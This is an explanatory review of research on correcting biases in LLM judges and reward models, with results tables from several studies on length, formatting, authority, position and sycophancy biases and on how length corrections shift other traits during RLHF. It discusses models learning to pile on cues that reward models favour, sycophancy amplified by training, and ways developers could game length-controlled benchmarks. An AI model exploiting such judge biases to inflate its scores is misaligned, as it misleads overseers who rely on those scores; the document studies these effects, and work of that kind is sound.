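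The table shows the change from the plain prompt, in percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B, in that order. The position row shows consistency between the two orders, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Bias | In the detector's training? | Change with the detector | Change with self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | +3.8, +2.2, +13.0 | +4.6, +0.8, +15.2 |
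| Position | Yes | −5.4, −3.8, −23.3 | +4.4, −1.8, +4.1 |
| Bandwagon | Yes | +1.0, +3.0, +2.4 | +2.0, +4.4, +6.0 |
| Sentiment | Yes | +1.2, +2.0, +3.4 | +3.4, +3.2, +3.6 |
| Authority | No | +2.4, +6.4, +10.8 | +5.6, +11.2, +14.6 |
| Confidence | No | 0.0, −1.0, −1.2 | +0.4, +3.8, +3.4 |
| Formatting | No | −2.6, −1.2, −2.6 | +0.8, +2.0, +4.4 |

On the unfamiliar biases, the detector lowered accuracy in five of nine tests, while self-debiasing raised it in all nine. A correction that only failed to transfer would have left accuracy unchanged, as happened with confidence bias in Claude, so in those five tests the detector made the judge worse. The losses were small, at 5 to 13 more wrong verdicts per test of 500 pairs. The detector did transfer to authority bias, where it helped all three judges.

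These losses don't establish that the judges' formatting bias grew stronger. Claude was already right on 488 of the 500 formatting pairs, so the detector could correct at most 12 verdicts but could spoil 488. On authority bias, the judges started at 51% to 79% accuracy, so even an unreliable detector could correct more verdicts than it spoiled. Occasional bad advice from the detector would lower accuracy where it started high and raise it where it started low, which is the pattern across the three unfamiliar biases. To tell bad advice from a stronger formatting bias, researchers would also need pairs in which the better answer has the formatting. Bad advice would cause errors on those pairs too, while a stronger formatting bias would reduce them.

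The largest losses were on position bias, which the detector was trained on, possibly because the detector reviews each order separately. If the judge changes its verdict in only one order in response, two verdicts that used to agree now conflict. The two studies also measured consistency differently. Yang and colleagues counted only pairs that the judge got right in both orders, while Yin and colleagues counted any matching verdicts, right or wrong.

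A larger detector might do better. Yang and colleagues made 32 comparisons involving length and bandwagon bias on LLMBar and JudgeBench, another benchmark of difficult judgments. The 8-billion-parameter detector lowered accuracy in seven of them, while a 14-billion-parameter version lowered it in only one.

### Can a judge review itself without side effects?

Self-debiasing looks better, but most of the experiment doesn't test whether correcting one bias worsens another. In most cases, Yin and colleagues measured only the bias they had asked the judge to check for. If a judge became more sensitive to formatting while checking for length bias, these tests would not have shown it.

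Two further tests on Claude Opus 4.6 come closer to the question. In one, the judge checked its verdict for any systematic bias, without being given a type. In the other, it received definitions of all seven biases but no hint of which applied. Here the same kind of review faced seven different biases:

| Bias | Plain prompt | Review for any bias | Review with seven definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
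| Length | 94.0% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Position | 87.4% | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| Bandwagon | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Sentiment | 86.4% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Authority | 78.8% | 80.8% | 84.4% |
| Confidence | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

The largest loss was 1.0 point on bandwagon bias, or five verdicts in 500. So a general review can reduce several biases without making any other much worse, at least in this judge. This result is weaker evidence about narrow corrections, because a warning against one bias might draw the judge's attention away from another.

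Warnings given before the first verdict had mixed results even on the biases they named. For authority bias, a warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while self-debiasing corrected 28. When reviewing its verdicts, the judge often identified a citation as fabricated but still labelled its verdict unbiased. For formatting, the warning lowered accuracy in all three judges, though by less than one point.

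The six tests that measure accuracy can also hide overcorrection, because the cue always favours the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the authority test, but it would be useless for comparing a well-sourced answer with an invented one. Yang and colleagues' test with correct long answers guards against this for length. An equivalent test for authority would put genuine citations on the correct answer.

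### Training a judge against twelve biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, changed the judge itself. They built a benchmark of twelve biases, including length, formatting, position, authority, confidence, bandwagon, gender and race. For most of the style biases, a language model rewrote the worse answer to add the biasing cue and the better answer to weaken or remove it. The main measure is bias sensitivity, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is present.

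Their training data included rejected answers rewritten in the same way, so that an attractive style no longer indicated the preferred answer. They trained language-model judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. They trained reward models to score the preferred answer above both the original rejected answer and the rewritten one. The table compares this bias-aware training with ordinary training:

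| Judge | Training | Accuracy without added cues | Accuracy with added cues | Bias sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, language-model judge | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, language-model judge | Bias-aware | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | Bias-aware | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
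| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Bias-aware | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Most of the large improvement comes from the rewritten answers. Adding them to the Qwen reward model's training data, while keeping the ordinary training method, reduced its bias sensitivity from 33.3% to 14.4%.

However, Zhou and colleagues report the trained language-model judges' sensitivity only as an average over all the biases. That average can fall by half even if sensitivity to one bias rises. Position, for example, accounts for 500 of the 4,504 test pairs, so a 10-point rise in position sensitivity would add only about 1.1 points to the average. They also didn't leave any bias out of the training to see whether it grew or shrank. The results show that a judge can be trained against many biases at once, but not that its sensitivity to each one fell.

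The accuracy figures also suggest some overcorrection. A judge that ignored the added cues should be about equally accurate with and without them, but all three bias-aware judges were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate when the worse answer had the cue. They may have learned to treat an attractive style as a sign of a bad answer, which would lead them to underrate good answers written in that style. The rewriting could also have made some of the worse answers easier to recognise, so the gap doesn't prove overcorrection. Again, testing pairs with the cue on the better answer would show whether it occurred.

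The language-model judge did best with one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary pairs. With equal numbers of each, its bias sensitivity was slightly higher, at 11.9%, and its accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of judges and reward models, fell from 79.7% to 75.2%. Its agreement on RMB, another general benchmark, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

Zhou and colleagues do give results for each bias in judges that other developers had already trained. Two of these are reward models from the developer Skywork, an older and a newer version, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. The newer one was less sensitive to eight of the nine biases that apply to reward models:

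| Bias | Older Skywork model | Newer Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Authority | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| Formatting | 46.8% | 20.4% |
| Confidence | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| Agreeing with or flattering the user | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Sentiment | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Specific-sounding detail | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| Gender | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| Race | 24.0% | 21.1% |

The remaining bias was almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues attribute the robustness of the newer Skywork models to larger and better-filtered preference data. Many biases fell and none grew noticeably, but this isn't a controlled test of a correction because the two models differ in several ways.

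### Debate and panels

Developers might hope that in a debate, a second model would catch the first one's mistakes, though debate doesn't target one particular bias. *Judging with Many Minds* tested debate between a judge and a critic. The judge scored two answers, the critic challenged the scores, and the judge then kept or revised them. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree.

The researchers measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a change that should not matter. They swapped the answers, lengthened one of them, added a claim about majority opinion or asked the judge to work through the task itself first. One round of debate lowered consistency on all four measures. The table gives the percentages on MT-Bench before and after that round:

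| Judge and critic | Position | Length | Majority claim | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B with itself | 77.2 → 69.6 | 73.6 → 65.4 | 72.8 → 68.7 | 79.5 → 72.3 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B with GPT-4o-mini | 77.2 → 62.1 | 73.6 → 60.6 | 72.8 → 65.6 | 79.5 → 66.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B with Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 → 75.4 | 73.6 → 66.0 | 72.8 → 72.1 | 79.5 → 75.2 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B with DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2 → 59.4 | 73.6 → 64.0 | 72.8 → 64.2 | 79.5 → 64.4 |
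| GPT-4o-mini with itself | 79.3 → 66.7 | 71.6 → 63.7 | 74.6 → 66.7 | 83.5 → 73.1 |

The same pairings also became less consistent on a second set of 439 answer pairs. Further rounds of debate recovered little of the loss.

The researchers describe this as amplified bias, but consistency can also fall because verdicts become less stable in general. A critic encouraged to disagree may change the result from one run to the next, even with an identical prompt. The measure also counts a switch away from the longer answer the same as a switch towards it. Since all four measures fell together, general instability is plausibly at least part of the explanation. Subtracting the changes that occur when the same debate runs twice would show how much of the drop remains.

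Panels did better than debates. In a panel, several models judged the answers independently, and another model, called a meta-judge, read their verdicts. Biases were about as strong as with a single judge when the meta-judge selected the best existing verdict, but weaker when it wrote its own. One difference is that the panel members formed their opinions separately, while the judge in a debate had to respond to a critic.

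The researchers also added a model corrected for position bias to both systems. The correction, PINE, changes how the model represents the order of its inputs, so that swapping the answers has no effect. Adding this model made debates less biased as the rounds continued but helped meta-judges much less. The researchers were studying its effect on position bias in particular, so this is evidence that a correction can spread from one model to the others in a debate, rather than from one bias to another.

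### Corrections for self-preference

Self-preference is harder to correct separately because a model's answers differ from others' in style as well as authorship. The simplest correction is to hide or change the author's name. Yin and colleagues tried this with verdicts rather than answers, telling Claude Opus 4.6 that the verdict it was reviewing was either its own or another model's. The choice of label changed the final results by at most 0.8 points on any of the seven biases. Relabeling therefore had no noticeable side effects, but there was also little sign of self-preference to remove.

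A judge's preference for its own model's answers may partly come from its other biases. Suppose the made-up linear judge's own model writes answers that have one more unit of formatting than other models' answers but are otherwise the same. With a formatting weight of 0.3, the judge gives its own model an extra 0.3 points, even though it gives no weight to authorship. Removing the formatting bias would then remove the self-preference too.

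If a developer instead corrected for authorship by deducting 0.3 points from every answer by the judge's own model, that model's average advantage would disappear, but the formatting bias would remain. Heavily formatted answers from other models would still gain points for their markdown. Plain-prose answers from the judge's own model would also lose 0.3 points, putting them at a disadvantage against equally good plain answers from other models.

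Real answers are harder to compare because they also differ in quality. Soumik gave the models matched instructions on depth and style, but notes that their answers may still differ in accuracy or completeness. A change in measured self-preference after a correction can therefore come from a change in how much weight the judge gives to authorship, how much it gives to a style that the model happens to use, or how well it recognises the better answer. An experiment would need to hold both style and quality fixed to tell these apart.

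## What does subtracting one bias from a score leave behind?

An analyst can also adjust the scores afterwards without changing the judge. In the linear judge, subtracting a cue's exact weight left the other weights unchanged. But nobody knows the exact weights of a real judge, so the result depends on how the analyst estimates the bias and which answers they use to estimate it.

### Win rates at equal length

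AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. In its 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answer to each instruction with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate was its average probability of winning. The benchmark randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because its designers had found that people favoured long answers too. Developers could therefore raise their models' win rates by making answers longer.

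Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by the difference in length, with that difference flattened so that each further increase counts for less. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The researchers delete the length term and recalculate the predictions to get the length-controlled win rate.

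Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8, leaving out the instruction term. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the flattened difference is 0.76, so length adds 0.61 to the log-odds. This brings them to +0.21, a win rate of 55%. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to −0.4 and the win rate to 40%.

Controlling for length made the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence that the increase wasn't due to chance was borderline (p = 0.07). Human voters have their own biases, so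 closer agreement with them doesn't establish that the adjusted scores are unbiased.

The adjustment controls only for length. In the example, the model term of −0.4 might consist of −0.9 for weaker content and +0.5 for heavy use of markdown. Deleting the length term leaves both parts in place, so the model wins 40% of the time instead of the 29% it would win on content alone. Any effect of a confident tone, or of GPT-4 Turbo's possible preference for its own baseline answers, would also remain in the score.

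Removing length bias may also remove some formatting bias. If a model uses headings mainly in its longer answers, the length coefficient includes part of the effect of the headings, and deleting the length term removes that part. If the model uses headings in every answer, the whole effect stays in the model term. Two models with the same formatting bias in their favour could therefore keep different amounts of it.

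When a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the regression also has to extrapolate, because it has few equal-length pairs to learn from. Developers could exploit the correction by cutting short the answers on which their model does badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length, and the corrected score would discount them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

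### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies a similar adjustment to human votes. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain the leaderboard's style control, which first appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added the answers' differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the rankings.

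The length difference is divided by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count as 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. All models share one coefficient for each style feature, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

In the 2024 rankings, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models once the regression included style, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Length had a much larger effect than the markdown features.

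Li and colleagues also compared rankings adjusted for length only, for markdown only and for both. Length and markdown tend to occur together, so if a regression includes only one of them, its estimated effect contains part of the other's, as in the linear judge. Including both separates the two effects. A leaderboard that adjusts for only one would therefore also remove some of the bias due to the other.

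Even the joint regression leaves out other features of style. By 2025, newer models on the leaderboard seemed more emotionally expressive. Chen, Chiang and colleagues therefore extended the controls to emoji and the sentiment of the answer in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Arena announced that it would add these controls to every category of the leaderboard. Developers may have turned to tone because length and markdown no longer raised their rankings, which would be a kind of bias substitution. But they could also have made their models more expressive because users like it, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

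All of these controls rely on observed votes, not experiments. For example, explaining each step can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression may then attribute voters' preference for the explanation to length.

### Calibrating reward scores against length

A straight line fits poorly when length bias is strong among short answers and weak among long ones. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a correction for reward models that fits a smooth curve instead, using a method called LOESS. For each answer, LOESS fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length. The line's value at that answer's length is the expected score. The expected scores across all lengths form a curve, which the analyst subtracts from the actual scores.

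The correction assumes that the curve contains only length bias. This assumption fails if prompts that need long answers also tend to receive higher scores, even if the reward model has no length bias when it compares answers to the same prompt.

Consider two prompts with two answers each. One asks for a fact and the other for an essay:

| Prompt | Length in words | Original score | After the pooled correction | After the within-prompt correction |
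|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Fact | 300 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Essay | 500 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Essay | 700 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

For each prompt, the answer with 200 more words scores one point more, or 0.5 points per 100 words. But a line fitted to all four answers has a slope of one point per 100 words, because the essay prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting this slope brings the pooled correlation between length and score to zero, but it also lowers the longer answer by two points relative to the shorter one, so the longer answer now loses by one point on both prompts.

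Subtracting the within-prompt slope of 0.5 gives the two answers to each prompt equal scores, which is correct if the answers are equally good. But the pooled correlation is still 0.89, because the essays still score higher than the facts. An auditor who checked only the pooled correlation would pass the first correction and fail the second.

This matters whenever a reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested the LOESS correction in that setting, using 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers, and each of five reward models chose the one with the highest score.

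On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction did what it was designed to do. The correlations within prompts were much less encouraging:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, an older model) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
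| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

The correction helped the older model on both sets. On AlpacaEval, the four leading models all ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before. On GSM8K, all four ended with stronger positive correlations than before, possibly because difficult problems lead to long answers with low scores. That would make the pooled slope negative, so subtracting it would add points to long answers.

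The correction had mixed effects on the chosen answers. On AlpacaEval, the corrected AllenAI and Skywork Qwen 8B models chose slightly worse answers, which won 48.7% and 48.2% of comparisons against the models' earlier choices. DeBERTa and Skywork Qwen 0.6B chose slightly better ones, and Skywork Llama showed no clear change. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other models' accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

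These results show overcorrection of length on AlpacaEval, but they can't establish bias substitution, because the researchers did not measure formatting, tone or any other cue. The within-prompt correlations are also weak, since even −0.228 corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in scores. The researchers used one LOESS setting for all five models, so tuning it for each model might have helped.

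### Removing a direction from a reward model

*One Bias After Another* corrects the reward model's internal representation instead of its scores. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a list of numbers, or vector. To find the part of the vector that represents length, the researchers averaged the vectors of verbose and concise correct answers to the same mathematics problems separately, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, along which verbose and concise answers differ.

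For a new answer with vector h, the correction removes the component along that direction:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

The vector p is a unit vector, and p · h measures how far h extends along it. The reward model calculates its score from h′, so two answers that differ only along p get the same score. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the length bias, but it also removes anything else the model represents along p, including information about quality.

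To test the method, the researchers measured how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, using first a concise and then a verbose version of the correct answer. The table gives accuracy before and after the correction:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
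| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |

DeBERTa preferred long answers. Its accuracy of 83.7% came from length, since it did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to prevent length bias, so this looks like overcorrection. Projection reduced the gap in all five models, although the improvement for Skywork Llama was too small to rule out chance.

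Projection also reduced bias against expressing uncertainty. Before projection, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Afterwards, the loss was at most 1.8 points, and two models slightly favoured the uncertain version. The method also reduced position bias, which here means favouring an option for its place in a list inside the question. On multiple-choice questions, this bias fell clearly in three of the five models but hardly changed in the other two.

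Projection can also remove too much. The researchers also tested whether a reward model preferred a high-confidence label on answers to questions it could judge correctly. For the AllenAI model, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.27. Removing half of the confidence direction raised it to 0.33, but removing all of it lowered it to 0.10. For Skywork Qwen 8B, full removal worked best, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The right amount to remove therefore differs between models, and to find it, a developer needs to know which answers are correct.

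Sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, was much harder to remove. Agreement is sometimes right, and the models seem to represent justified and unjustified agreement in much the same way. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, projection reduced how often Skywork Qwen 8B accepted a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model got worse in both respects, accepting wrong suggestions more often (up from 75.6% to 88.7%) and correct ones much less often (down from 96.3% to 27.6%).

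The researchers also classify sensitivity to particular models' writing styles as resistant, though the evidence is weaker than for sycophancy. They trained simple classifiers to recognise style from the reward model's vectors, then removed the direction the classifiers used. A second classifier did little better than chance in four of the five models, which suggests that much of the linear style signal lay along one direction. This doesn't test whether removing that direction would make the rewards fairer.

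The researchers tested each bias after removing its own direction, but did not report whether the other biases changed, such as whether removing the uncertainty direction affected length bias. They also measured general accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The average over the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when they removed the length direction, and was also 69.3% when they removed several directions together. This makes severe damage unlikely, but average accuracy can stay level while one bias grows and another shrinks.

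The one clear side effect was in a Skywork model, where removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average score gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2 points but barely changed accuracy. This would hardly matter to a developer who only uses the model to rank answers, but it might matter to one who uses the scores to train another model, because the size of the gaps affects how strongly the reward influences training.

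Projection also did better than LOESS when the reward models chose among 64 answers. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the within-prompt correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, compared with 0.12 after LOESS, and the chosen answers improved for four of the five models. The comparison partly reflects how the researchers fitted the two methods, since they built the projection from long and short answers to the same prompt but fitted LOESS to answers pooled across prompts. The AllenAI model chose worse answers even though its correlation fell almost to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011. Its new choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the old ones, a smaller share than after LOESS.

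### Correcting five style cues together

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* targets five cues: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. For each cue, the researchers found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with it across 500 examples. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace the activity of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, with its median value. They aim to score every answer as though it had the same amount of each cue.

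They compared this intervention with two corrections for length alone, LOESS and a fixed deduction per character. One test used RM-Bench, a benchmark in which either the better or the worse answer has the more attractive style, meaning more length or markdown. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in both cases:

| Reward model | Correction | Better answer has the style | Worse answer has the style |
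|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM | Fixed length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| GRM | LOESS | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| GRM | Five cues | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | LOESS | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX | Five cues | 89.0% | 49.0% |

LOESS almost removed the style bias in GRM but reversed it in FsfairX, which became 20 points more accurate when the worse answer had the attractive style. This reversal doesn't show in FsfairX's overall accuracy, which was 71.3% both before and after. The five-cue intervention avoided the reversal mainly because it changed so little, and it slightly increased the gap in FsfairX.

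The researchers then had the reward models choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The next table shows how often the chosen answer had more of a cue, counting only pairs in which the two answers differed on it. A figure of 50% means no association:

| Reward model | Correction | Length | Paragraphs | Exclamation marks | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 54.9% | 55.9% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
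| GRM | Fixed length penalty | 25.7% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 55.4% |
| GRM | LOESS | 52.7% | 55.2% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| GRM | Five cues | 51.7% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| FsfairX | None | 63.2% | 57.4% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 41.1% | 46.3% | 48.7% | 59.3% |
| FsfairX | LOESS | 41.7% | 44.1% | 47.6% | 61.3% |
| FsfairX | Five cues | 63.4% | 57.8% | 53.0% | 68.3% |

Both length corrections lowered the figures for paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text in both reward models. The linear judge predicts this spillover when cues are positively correlated. It mostly helped, because it weakened strong preferences. But the fixed penalty turned GRM's mild preference for more paragraphs into a stronger preference for fewer. These figures measure total associations, so they don't show whether the weight of any other cue changed.

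One result does look like bias substitution. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the chosen and rejected answers, then counted cues in its new answers. With uncorrected GRM labels, the trained model used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. With the fixed length penalty it used 0.66, and with LOESS 0.62, even though its answers were shorter. The five-cue intervention left the number almost unchanged, at 0.49.

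The evidence is weak, however. The increase is about one extra exclamation mark in every six to eight answers, and it did not occur with FsfairX labels. The length corrections had also made GRM less likely to choose answers with more exclamation marks, so its choices don't obviously explain the increase.

Correcting several cues at once also had side effects. Among pairs in which the better answer had fewer paragraphs, GRM's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.6% and FsfairX's from 75.6% to 74.9%. Paragraph count was one of the five targeted cues, so accuracy should have risen. The researchers suspect that the interventions for different cues interfere with one another.

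### When length carries quality

A user who asks for a detailed travel itinerary has good reason to prefer a long answer, but the corrections so far treat length as something to remove. Bu and colleagues (2025) examined such prompts, on which human annotators favoured the longer answer, and tested two corrections. One balances the training data so that longer answers are not preferred more often than shorter ones. The other gives the reward model separate outputs for length and content and keeps only the content score.

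*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that both corrections weakened the correlation between reward and length but also lowered overall agreement with human preferences. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts that called for longer answers. Losing real information about quality would explain this even if no other bias grew.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to think about this loss by dividing what makes an answer win into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. In the paper's controlled experiments, length affected verdicts by changing the information mass.

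On this account, a preference for longer answers can be partly legitimate. Adding opening hours to an itinerary increases both its length and its information mass, while repeating the same sights in different words increases only its length. A correction based on word count treats the two additions alike, so if it removes the whole advantage of long answers, it also removes the credit for the opening hours.

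When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model for concise answers, its length-controlled win rate fell from 50.0% to 41.9%. Some of that fall could come from leftover length bias, but the concise answers may also have omitted something useful, so even a perfect correction for length bias might not make the two rates equal.

Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer from the same range of lengths. The judge would compare a 300-word answer with another of roughly 300 words, so padding would take up space that could hold information. Unlike a regression, this method doesn't have to estimate what would happen at lengths a model rarely produces. But it can't show whether 300 words was the right length for the question, and the judge can still favour an answer for its headings if the other has none.

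## What happens when a model is trained on a corrected reward?

A judge that grades finished answers can only choose among the answers it receives. In training, the model writes new answers at every step and learns to write more of whatever scores well. A bias that remains after a correction can therefore matter more in training than in grading. The bias may rarely change which of two existing answers wins, but the model can learn to add more and more of the favoured cue to its answers.

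*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives an example that involves only length. The reward favoured short answers, and the researchers corrected it at different strengths, testing the models on competition mathematics. Without correction, answers became 35% shorter during training. Two intermediate strengths changed their length by −4% and +13%, and full correction made them 34% longer. Full correction had reversed the bias, so training lengthened answers just as it had shortened them under the original reward.

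### How a correction for length can change another feature

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained on score alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers also penalise it for moving away from the starting model:

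objective = average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how much the new model's probabilities for possible answers differ from the starting model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β). With β = 1, if one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

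If the reward favours long answers, everything that tends to come with length in the starting model's answers becomes more common too. *Reward Bias Substitution* works out the exact change for a linear reward and normally distributed features. If length has a weight of c in the reward, removing it changes the average of another feature by:

−(covariance with length) × c / β

Suppose the other feature is how confident an answer sounds, and the starting model hedges more in its longer answers, so confidence and length have a covariance of −0.3. With both features in standard units, c = 1 and β = 1, the change in confidence is −(−0.3) × 1/1 = +0.3. The model ends up sounding 0.3 standard deviations more confident than after training on the uncorrected reward. If the covariance were +0.3, confidence would fall by 0.3. Halving β would double either change.

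The formula does not include the reward's own weight for confidence, so confidence rises by 0.3 even if that weight is zero. In that case, the uncorrected reward had been lowering confidence by giving higher scores to long, hedged answers, and the correction only returns it to the starting model's level. Confidence can rise above that level if the reward gives confidence a positive weight, or if the developer deducts more for length than the reward had been adding.

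The same formula applies to quality. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, removing the length weight lowers average quality, even if no other bias changes.

The covariance has to be computed from the starting model's own answers, which may differ from those in an audit set. Two developers could train different starting models on the same corrected reward and see confidence rise in one and fall in the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a related result, that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers.

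A correction can also change the spread of the scores. Halving every score gap has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so the trained model stays closer to the starting model even though the ranking of answers is unchanged.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The researchers behind *Reward Bias Substitution* also tested a correction on a real model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. A Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored its answers to general prompts. The training algorithm, GRPO, had the model write four answers to each prompt and made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers corrected the reward with a fixed length penalty:

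corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens/100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8. At 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer needs four more points from the reward model to get the same corrected reward. They trained four models at each value of λ, with different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

To measure confidence, they asked 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, and had the model give an answer with the probability that it was right. They then calculated how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and measured sycophancy by how often a model gave up a correct answer after the user questioned it.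 The table gives averages, with 95% intervals for the trained models:

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
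| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
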